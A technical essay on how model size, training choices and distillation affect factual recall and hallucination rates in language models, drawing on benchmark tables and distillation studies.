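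Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That range includes zero, but it also includes gains of up to 4 points a year, so "no gain" is slightly too strong. Even the top of the range is well below the progress in reasoning, where models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

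Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result in several ways on the first version's data, and it held each time. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the landmarks, and scored the answers both with and without the floor at zero.

A new lightweight model can therefore match last year's flagship at coding or mathematics while storing far fewer facts. Users who judge it by its reasoning tend to overestimate its factual knowledge.

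"Size" here should mean total parameters. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parameters are active on each token. For these models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%, which fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the active counts fall in a narrow range. When they instead used models' scores to predict each count, the predictions were only about 13% worse for active parameters, so total parameters still seem the better guide, but not by a wide margin.

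### Size doesn't determine guessing

Li also recorded whether models answered wrongly or declined when they didn't know. On the three rarest tiers, Li reports conditional hallucination rates of 89–97% for small Gemma models, 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 3–4% for GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and 3–28% for Claude models.

Some of these ranges don't match Li's results for individual models. Those results imply rates of about 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude 3 Haiku, both outside the Claude range. They also imply about 96% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Li reports 35% in the text. The table below therefore uses rates calculated from the accuracy and error share that Li lists for each model. These rates are approximate because Li rounds both figures and gives half credit for some answers about researchers.

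| Model | Accuracy, all seven tiers | Error share, three rarest tiers | Conditional hallucination rate, three rarest tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 6% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 81% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 49% | 98% |
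| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 21% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 36% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 30% | 45% |

Accuracy rises with size in every family, but the conditional rate has no such pattern. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B are about the same size and store almost none of these rare facts, but Gemma gives a wrong answer to nearly every question and Llama to about one in 25. Since both models lack the facts, the gap has to come from how Google and Meta trained them to respond when they lack the answer.

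Within a family, the largest model can make the most false statements. GPT-5 gets far more of the rare questions right than GPT-5 nano, but it also gets about four times as many wrong because it attempts so many more. In the GPT-4.1 family, by contrast, all versions guess most of the time, so the version with the most factual knowledge makes the fewest errors. In OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss pair, the larger model has more factual knowledge and guesses less.

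Li calls the split between wrong and declined answers a stable signature of the vendor. The OpenAI rows make that hard to accept. The rate goes from 98% for GPT-4.1 to 39% for GPT-5 and back up to 91% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models also moved a good deal, with Claude Sonnet 4 declining far more often than its predecessor. The split looks more like a signature of a particular release. (Li finds a better sign of shared ancestry in matching wrong answers, which a later section covers.)

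The wording of the questions probably lowers all these rates. About 43% of the questions in the three rarest tiers ask about a researcher and tell the model to say so if it doesn't know who the person is. Gemma and Llama might both guess more without that instruction, but every model saw the same wording, so it can't explain why the two differ.

Hallucination rates also depend on the kind of fact. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Capitals are easier, but a model can also always guess a year, because any four-digit number looks plausible.

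### Splitting a gap into knowledge and guessing

The identity from the first section makes it possible to say how much of a gap between two models comes from each cause. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra an accuracy of 61.6% and a conditional rate of 49.8%. GPT-6 Luna has an accuracy of 39.6% and a conditional rate of 79.3%. Their error shares are therefore

Astra: 0.384 × 0.498 = 19.1%

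Luna: 0.604 × 0.793 = 47.9%

which leaves a gap of 28.8 points.

If Luna had Astra's level of knowledge but kept its own guessing rate, its error share would be 0.384 × 0.793 = 30.5%, which is 17.4 points lower than it is now. Changing only its guessing rate to match Astra's would lower its error share by 17.8 points, to 0.604 × 0.498 = 30.1%. These reductions add up to more than the gap between the two models' error shares because each is smaller once the other has been made.

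The fair way to share out the overlap is to make the changes in both orders and average the results. In symbols, if m is the share of questions a model misses and h is its conditional rate, then

gap in error share = (average h × difference in m) + (average m × difference in h).

By this calculation, 14.2 points of the gap between Luna and Astra come from Luna knowing less and 14.6 from it guessing more. In theory, OpenAI could remove about half of the gap by getting Luna to guess less, without teaching it any new facts.

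The same calculation for Anthropic's models has a very different result.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error share | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.6% | 79.3% | 47.9% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 70.0% | 22.1% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.7% | 34.2% | 22.3% | 39% |

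(The last column ignores partial answers.)

Haiku has less knowledge than Luna and much less than Fable. The knowledge gap with Fable alone would put Haiku's error share about 17.5 points above Fable's, but Haiku also guesses less readily, which lowers its error share by almost exactly the same amount. If it guessed as readily as Fable, it would get about 46% of the questions wrong, much like Luna.

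If "hallucinate" refers to the error share, the smaller model hallucinates more in this OpenAI pair but not in this Anthropic pair. Haiku's conditional rate is half of Fable's, but a larger share of its attempted answers are wrong (39% against 24%). Fable gives twice as many right answers as Haiku for the same number of wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a search tool or a person handles the questions Haiku declines.

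The split does not measure causes precisely, because a smaller model also misses easier questions, and models may guess more on those. Li's results for Llama 3.2 1B suggest they do. The model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about half of the questions it missed in the second and third tiers, but on only 4% of those it missed in the three rarest. A model may be more likely to guess when a name is vaguely familiar than when it is completely unknown. Some of what the calculation attributes to Luna's guessing could therefore come indirectly from its lack of knowledge.

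Very small models can be extremely cautious. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model from a Chinese open-source project, had the lowest conditional rate on the previous set of AA-Omniscience questions, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its error share was also at most 1%, since the error share never exceeds the conditional rate. These figures don't measure how many questions the model could answer.

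### When the answer should be in a document

Size might matter less when the model doesn't have to remember anything. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this with 35 open models of 1 to 480 billion parameters. Roig used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so the right answers were known in advance and no model could have seen them in training.

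Some questions were about facts in a document. Others were traps, about people or things that weren't in any of the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. Any specific answer to a trap is made up, as with questions about imaginary animals.

Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the larger ones were better at finding facts in documents but not always better at recognizing that a fact was missing. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the 8-billion-parameter model found 67% of the facts that were there, the 70-billion model 90% and the 405-billion model 95%. When asked about facts that weren't there, the models invented answers 40%, 50% and 27% of the time, respectively, at the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) where each did best.

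Training made a larger difference than size in several cases. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B invented answers to 57% of the traps, while Qwen3 4B 2507, an updated version of the same size, did so for 25%. That is close to the 20% rate of Qwen3 235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters. The rate also fell from 26% for DeepSeek V3 to 6% for its successor, V3.1.

Roig concludes that model family matters more than size. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek results suggest that the particular release matters more than either, since these large changes happened within a family. Size may still matter. Only seven of the 35 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of the traps, and all seven have at least 80 billion total parameters. But most of them are recent models from developers whose models did well at several sizes, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

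Like Gemini 4 Argon, Llama 3.2 1B is much more cautious when answering from memory than when answering from a document. It gave wrong answers to only 4% of Li's rarest questions but invented answers to 47% of Roig's traps. To decline a trap, a model has to notice that something is missing from a long text, where it can easily mistake similar names and figures for the answer. A small model that admits it has never heard of an obscure researcher may still make up a date that is missing from a contract.

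## How could distillation teach a model to hallucinate?

Distillation can teach a small model to guess. A large teacher can answer many questions that its student can't, and a student trained on the teacher's answers may learn to reply confidently whether or not it has the facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023. Later experiments support much of it but also show that the outcome depends on the distillation method. Some methods may even make a student less overconfident.

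### How a student learns from its teacher

The simplest way to distill a model is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, saves one response to each and trains the student to predict that response token by token. This works even with a commercial model whose owner hides its probabilities. But Cui and Pei (2026) point out in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that a single response doesn't show how unsure the teacher was. If a teacher gives a 60% chance that a college opened in 1887 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1889, the saved response states only one of those years.

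A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them at every position in the text. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, combine this with ordinary fine-tuning:

loss = L_text + α × L_teacher

L_text measures how badly the student predicts the next token of the training text, L_teacher measures how poorly the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two.

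In both methods, the student usually trains on text it didn't generate. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, which it never saw in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the response. The teacher then assigns probabilities to each next token in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that Google and Alibaba use on-policy distillation for Gemini and Qwen models.

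The teacher's probabilities can mislead the student. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong responses that a small Qwen3 model gave to the same hard questions. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities favoured the wrong response for about 66% of the prompts.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Developers usually measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer a, then

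forward KL = Σ T(a) × ln(T(a) / S(a))

reverse KL = Σ S(a) × ln(S(a) / T(a))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. (In practice it runs over possible next tokens, but whole answers make the idea easier to see.) Forward KL heavily penalises a student for missing an answer that the teacher favours. Reverse KL penalises it for favouring an answer that the teacher considers unlikely.

Suppose a user asks for the name of one of a company's two founders. The teacher names each founder about half the time and, very rarely, an early investor. The student is too small to learn this pattern and can only spread its probability evenly over the three names or put nearly all of it on one.

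| | Founder 1 | Investor (wrong) | Founder 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Training with forward KL favours the spread-out student, which outputs the investor's name a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which is right 99% of the time but almost never outputs the second founder's name. Zhan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for small students in general and consider reverse KL the better choice for them.

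But the narrow student does well here only because both founders are right answers. If the teacher had split its probability between two years because it was uncertain which was right, the narrow student would assign 98% probability to one of them. That answer would be wrong about half the time if the teacher's uncertainty was justified.

### Learning to answer without knowing

In a talk reported by the news site The Decoder, Schulman described fine-tuning as teaching a model how to use the facts it already stores. One of his examples was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the correct answer teaches a model that has stored the title to state what it knows, but the same example teaches a model that hasn't stored it to answer anyway. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would therefore hallucinate more. In 2021, Leo Gao had argued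 more generally in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that a model imitating someone better informed has to guess the missing information, then acts as confidently as if it had seen it.

Suppose a teacher model knows that a small college opened in 1887, but the student model has never stored the date. The training example is the question and the answer "1887". The student starts with a 90% chance of declining to answer and spreads the other 10% evenly over 500 plausible years. It gives the right year a probability of 1 in 5,000, so its loss, −ln(1/5,000), is about 8.5.

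The student can lower this loss by memorising the year, which helps with only one college. It can also lower the loss by guessing a plausible year instead of declining to answer. Guessing raises the probability of the right year to 1 in 500, which lowers the loss to about 6.2, and it works for every college in the training data that the student has no information about. After thousands of such examples, the student has learned to answer questions about founding years with a plausible year, and it does the same when a user asks about a college that wasn't in the training data.

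Goldberg (2023) sets out this argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and adds the opposite case. Even a knowledgeable teacher has gaps, and if it replies "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered, the student learns to decline even though it knows the answer. This is most likely when the two models come from different developers and learned from different data, because a small student seldom knows much that a larger model in its own family doesn't.

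Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections, so the argument needed direct tests. One objection was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store the new fact, as pretraining does, so the student needn't learn to guess. The other was that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT study, which Schulman co-wrote, models fine-tuned on example answers hallucinated less than the base models.

### Early tests: imitating ChatGPT

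*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But fine-tuning lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT scored 31%.

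The students had picked up ChatGPT's manner but not its knowledge. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA's responses had an authoritative tone, compared with 98–99% after imitation training and 98% for ChatGPT.

These results fit Schulman's prediction but don't prove it. Gudibande and colleagues didn't measure how often the models declined to answer, and they suspected that accuracy fell because conversational training data is a poor match for a short-answer test. When they trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Training on a teacher's factual answers can therefore improve a student's accuracy, but the student might still guess more, since accuracy doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

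### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues directly tested the effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varying example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

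The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. (This may be why imitation on factual questions worked for Gudibande and colleagues, who made only one pass.) But after 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the original model had reliably answered. One trained only on reliably known facts stayed at about 98%.

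A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that weren't in the training set, such as who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

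They also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown, this change reduced the share of test questions the model answered from 100% to 58.7% and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. Across all the test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

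Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured how much a model forgot of what it once knew. Schulman's claim is about what a model does when it never knew the fact. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They expected the model to learn one "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar, which would be the distribution of answers with the lowest loss across all the unfamiliar training examples.

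One experiment used multiple-choice training data in which the answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to choosing B half the time and C half the time, because it had learned the pattern of answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

They then fine-tuned the model on trivia questions. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as the answer, the model instead declined to answer more often as familiarity fell. When the same number of "I don't know" answers didn't match the gaps in the model's knowledge, its responses no longer varied with how familiar the question was. That is close to Goldberg's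 mirror case, because a teacher's "I don't know" reflects gaps in the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's.

If Kang and colleagues are right, a student should copy its teacher's mix of responses to questions the student finds unfamiliar. If the teacher declines 10% of those questions and answers the rest correctly, the student would decline about 10% of unfamiliar questions and guess on the rest. A more knowledgeable teacher would decline fewer, so its student would guess more.

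Schulman and Goldberg both proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, since it can penalise a made-up answer. Kang and colleagues found that whether this works depends on the scoring. When a right answer earned 2 points and either a wrong answer or declining earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining earned 0, it declined. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

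### Forgetting is a separate problem

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 2024 result with newer Qwen and Llama models. When the models were trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, their accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. Without the unknown facts, it didn't fall. The models had learned nearly all the unknown facts, so fine-tuning can store new facts, though it can damage old ones in the process. This partly answers the objection to Goldberg.

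They then tested whether a habit of answering without knowing caused the damage. They taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so a general habit should have done similar harm. But a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. Names that were partly code caused a drop between the two.

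Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan there too. Their work is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, although a model might also learn a guessing habit that applies only to things with code-like names.

Kaplan and colleagues' result doesn't refute Schulman, because they count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning, so they measure forgetting. Fine-tuning on a teacher's facts can make a student forget, but it can also make the student guess about things it never knew. Kang and colleagues' results are better evidence on guessing.

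Distillation also reduced forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model early in training and used it as a teacher, using forward KL to keep the student's probabilities close to the copy's. This self-distillation cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the student still learned the new facts. It also helped on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that developers have used to imitate OpenAI's models. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation.

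### On-policy distillation passes on skills better than facts

Tang and Yang created random tables that turn two digits into a third, so that no model could work out these facts by reasoning. The students knew 20 tables and the teacher knew five more. Separately, Tang and Yang gave some teachers the new skill of combining results from the tables in branching calculations. Students learned from these teachers by on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

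The students' accuracy, averaged over four models, rose from under 1% to 79% on new kinds of branching calculation, but reached only 13% on the teacher's extra facts. The pattern was similar on real questions. A Qwen3 student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9% on competition mathematics but fell from 11.3% to 9.6% on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, even though its teacher scored 84.6% and the student had practised on the same questions.

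The direction of the KL divergence explains most of this. If the teacher gives 1887 a probability of 97% and the student gives it 0.1%, that year adds about 6.7 to the forward KL but changes the reverse KL by less than 0.01, because reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability. Reverse KL still pushes the student away from its wrong years, but barely towards the right one. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the extra facts rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text made almost no difference to the facts learned.

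Reverse KL could therefore produce the kind of student that Schulman warned about. In the failed calculations that Tang and Yang examined, the student wrote every step in the teacher's format but filled in wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135. However, the student had no way to decline to answer, so the experiment can't show whether on-policy distillation makes a student guess more often.

### The case that distillation reduces overconfidence

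Ordinary fine-tuning treats one next token as right and every other as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "The student did well in". If the training text continues with "physics", the model learns to give "maths" no probability, although it would be just as reasonable. A teacher's probabilities give some weight to both words. A student that matches a teacher's 60–40 split between 1887 and 1889 likewise learns that the date is uncertain, which it couldn't learn from a response that states only 1887.

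Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities can recover some of this uncertainty by saving several responses to each prompt. With ten responses, the student's training data would include 1887 about six times and 1889 about four times. Cui and Pei show that the random error from sampling the teacher shrinks in proportion to the number of responses.

The weakness of this argument is that the probabilities reflect the teacher's uncertainty, not the student's. If the teacher assigns 97% probability to 1887, the student trains on nearly the same target as a plain text answer, however little it has learned about the college. Matching probabilities should therefore help with questions where the teacher is uncertain, but do little about the many facts that only the teacher has learned. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether summaries stayed faithful to their sources, and found small gains.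 Self-distillation largely avoids the problem because the teacher is a frozen copy of the student and has learned almost exactly the same facts.

Researchers disagree about whether on-policy distillation makes overconfidence better or worse. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that it makes overconfidence worse because the teacher has information the student lacks, and proposes training the student on confidence targets based on the student's own abilities. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to reduce overconfidence. The teacher corrects a smaller student's estimates of how reliable each part of an answer is, so that the student commits only to the reliable parts. These positions are compatible if the outcome depends on what the teacher demonstrates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, found no study of whether on-policy distillation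 helps a student keep its teacher's calibration.

### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms have different effects on accuracy and on the conditional hallucination rate, so measuring both before and after distillation can help tell them apart.

| Mechanism | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student repeats facts it doesn't hold | Little change | Rises | Teacher knows far more than the student |
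| Student copies the teacher's "I don't know" | Falls | Falls | Teacher and student learned from different data |
| New facts interfere with old ones | Falls | Could go either way | Long training on names like those already stored |
| On-policy training with reverse KL | Little change on facts, gains in reasoning | Depends on how the teacher responds | Facts to which the student gives almost no probability |
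| Student matches the teacher's probabilities | Little change | Falls if doubt leads the student to decline | Questions the teacher is unsure about |

The last row includes a condition because a student can become less confident without declining to answer more often. A student that gives "1887" a 60% chance may still answer "1887" every time, unless its training also taught it to decline when unsure.

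## Do distilled, pruned and quantised models hallucinate more in tests?

Distilled models don't consistently hallucinate more than other models of their size. In one controlled study, distillation made news summaries slightly more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning did. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model recalls about as many facts as the undistilled version, but other distilled models have lost accuracy on factual questions. Pruning can make a model lose many of its rarer facts, and the effect of quantisation depends on how far and when a developer lowers the precision.

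The fairest test compares a distilled model with an undistilled one of the same size and otherwise similar training. Comparing a student with its larger teacher mostly measures the difference in size, since the student would store fewer facts even if it had been trained without distillation.

### Summaries after distillation

Nguyen and colleagues came close to this fair test. They fine-tuned each of three small models in two ways on Dolly, a set of general instructions and responses. In the ordinary version, the model learned only from the text. In the distilled version, it also learned to match the probabilities of a larger teacher model from the same family, which had already trained on Dolly.

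The students then summarised news articles from two collections they hadn't trained on, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries). Vectara's detection model scored how well each article supported its summary. A second detector checked for invented passages by measuring how the student divided its attention between the article and its own text. The table gives the results for the setting with the most weight on the teacher, and higher scores are better.

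| Student (teacher) | Articles | Vectara score, ordinary | Vectara score, distilled | Second detector, ordinary | Second detector, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (13B) | CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 | 87.7 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B (13B) | XSUM | 73.8 | 76.2 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (70B) | CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (70B) | XSUM | 79.2 | 80.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
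| Qwen 2.5 7B (32B) | CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (32B) | XSUM | 76.0 | 77.6 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

Distillation raised the Vectara score in all six cases, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. But the distilled model scored lower on the second detector in three of the six, and many of the differences are no larger than the spread between training runs. The Llama 2 student also trained on extra text written by its teacher, so the teacher's probabilities alone may not explain its gain, which was the largest of the three.

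The study is decent evidence that training a student to match a teacher's probabilities doesn't harm faithfulness compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and may help a little. It doesn't show whether either version was more faithful than the student was before fine-tuning, and it isn't evidence about how often a distilled model invents facts from memory.

### One teacher answer or several

Cui and Pei tested whether student models do better when trained on several of the teacher's answers to each question. They used very small, old models. The teacher was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the students were copies of the even smaller DistilGPT2. The questions came from BioASQ, a biomedical test written by experts.

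Each answer's score was the similarity between its vector and the reference answer's vector, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average score was 0.319 for student models that saw one teacher answer per question, 0.346 for those that saw three and 0.353 for those that saw five. It was 0.365 when some of the noise in the five answers was also averaged out.

The student models' answers moved closer to the reference answers, which Cui and Pei describe as a reduction in hallucination. The change could mean fewer errors or just more suitable wording, because similarity is a poor measure of truth. "The college opened in 1887" and "The college opened in 1889" would score as nearly identical, although at most one is right.

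Their evidence on overconfidence is mixed too. Students trained on one randomly sampled answer per question gave less varied responses than the teacher, as the argument about lost uncertainty predicts. But in another experiment, 20 students trained on the same saved answers gave slightly more varied responses than the teacher.

Small random changes to the student's starting weights also produced noticeably different students, even when the teacher's answers were the same. Developers usually release only one distilled model of each size, so some of its behaviour may be due to chance in training. If larger models are as sensitive as DistilGPT2, a single released model is weak evidence about distillation in general.

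### Students that researchers misled on purpose

Zhan and colleagues deliberately produced the most dramatic failures, in distilled students that confidently made things up on knowledge questions. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to keep its own accuracy while moving its probabilities away from those of a small model, so that anyone who distilled the teacher would get a bad student. A developer could use this method to stop competitors from copying a model.

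They also distilled the same students from unmodified teachers, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL. This is "Normal" in the table, which shows accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

| Student | Teacher | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 68.9% | 34.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Normal | 70.5% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Sabotaged | 27.6% | 27.5% | 10.7% |
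| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 74.4% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Normal | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Sabotaged | 26.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% |

Normal distillation left accuracy roughly unchanged or raised it. Students of sabotaged teachers scored little better on CommonsenseQA than the 20% expected from random guessing on its five-option questions.

Zhan and colleagues examined how the misled students failed on questions they had answered correctly before distillation. On knowledge questions, the misled students often wrote fluent but false answers. On reasoning questions, they often reached the right answer, started an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same partial response, it kept the right answer 89–95% of the time.

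The invented answers also varied between attempts. On SuperGPQA, the misled Qwen student got 39% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right for fewer than 5%. Some of those correct answers were lucky, since a model that guesses at random among several options will often be right at least once in 16 attempts. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the teacher learned to guess during reinforcement learning and that the students learned this from it. They didn't test this separately, and the students had no option to decline to answer.

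The tendency mentioned earlier, for a teacher's probabilities to favour a wrong response over a right one, also depends on the test and the model family. The Qwen3 teachers favoured the wrong response for 60–66% of prompts on SuperGPQA, but for only 32–39% on mathematics and CommonsenseQA. Gemma 3 teachers favoured it for fewer than 40% of prompts on every test. Larger teachers weren't reliably more accurate. On SuperGPQA, the rate rose from 60% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to 66% for the 32-billion one.

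This preference doesn't fully explain the collapse either. On MMLU-Pro, the normal Qwen3 teacher favoured the wrong response for 47.6% of prompts and the sabotaged one for 47.2%, yet the normal teacher's student scored 45.7% and the sabotaged teacher's scored 12.3%. Something else about the sabotaged probabilities must have caused most of the drop. The experiment shows that a sabotaged teacher can greatly lower a student's score, but it's poor evidence that ordinary distilled models hallucinate more.

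### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek published six distilled versions of R1, its reasoning model. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 responses, most of them reasoning written by R1, and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. Because the starting models are public, outsiders can compare each distilled model with an undistilled model of the same size.

Li tested two of the six on the seven tiers of increasingly rare facts described earlier. The distilled Llama model started from Llama 3.3 70B. The best comparison for the distilled Qwen model in Li's results is QwQ 32B, which Alibaba trained from the same Qwen 2.5 32B base using reinforcement learning.

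| Model | Training | Accuracy, all tiers | Third tier | Fourth tier | Fifth tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Teacher | 70.3% | 96% | 87% | 68% |
| R1-Distill Llama 70B | Distilled | 57.2% | 85% | 66% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled from R1 | 56.8% | 84% | 71% | 30% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | Distilled | 43.5% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| QwQ 32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 76% | 40% | 13% |

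The distilled Llama model is 13 points behind its teacher, R1, and level with Llama 3.3, the model it started from. It closed about 3% of the gap between the two, so it gained almost none of R1's extra factual knowledge. Its accuracy was five points lower than Llama 3.3's in the fourth tier and six points higher in the fifth, but each tier has at most 200 questions, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

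The distilled model reasons before it answers and Llama 3.3 doesn't, which complicates the comparison. Across 30 pairs in Li's results, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, although the effect ranged from −11 to +17. Distillation might have lowered the Llama model's accuracy by a couple of points, which reasoning then restored.

The distilled Qwen model did worse than QwQ, especially in the fourth tier. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning first can't explain the gap. But this comparison is rougher than the Llama one, because Li's totals imply that the distilled model's score is based on fewer of the hard questions. It also compares a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning, and either method could have changed what the model recalls.

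### Tests of distillation-only training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. It grouped the reasoning models by training method: fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning alone on a stronger model's output (distillation). The last group included DeepSeek's distilled models and small Qwen3 models.

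The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) counts 12 pairs of models. All four models with the full recipe were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests, while most models in the other two groups were less accurate on both. Yao and colleagues conclude that distillation alone makes reasoning models more prone to hallucination.

However, this conclusion is based on accuracy. Most of these distilled models gave fewer correct answers, but that doesn't show whether they gave more wrong ones, because a model can also decline to answer. Suppose distillation lowers a model's accuracy from 20% to 17%. If the model still answers wrongly on 80% of the questions it doesn't get right, declining the rest, its wrong answers rise from 64% to about 66% of all questions. If it also becomes more cautious and that 80% falls to 70%, its wrong answers drop to 58% of all questions.

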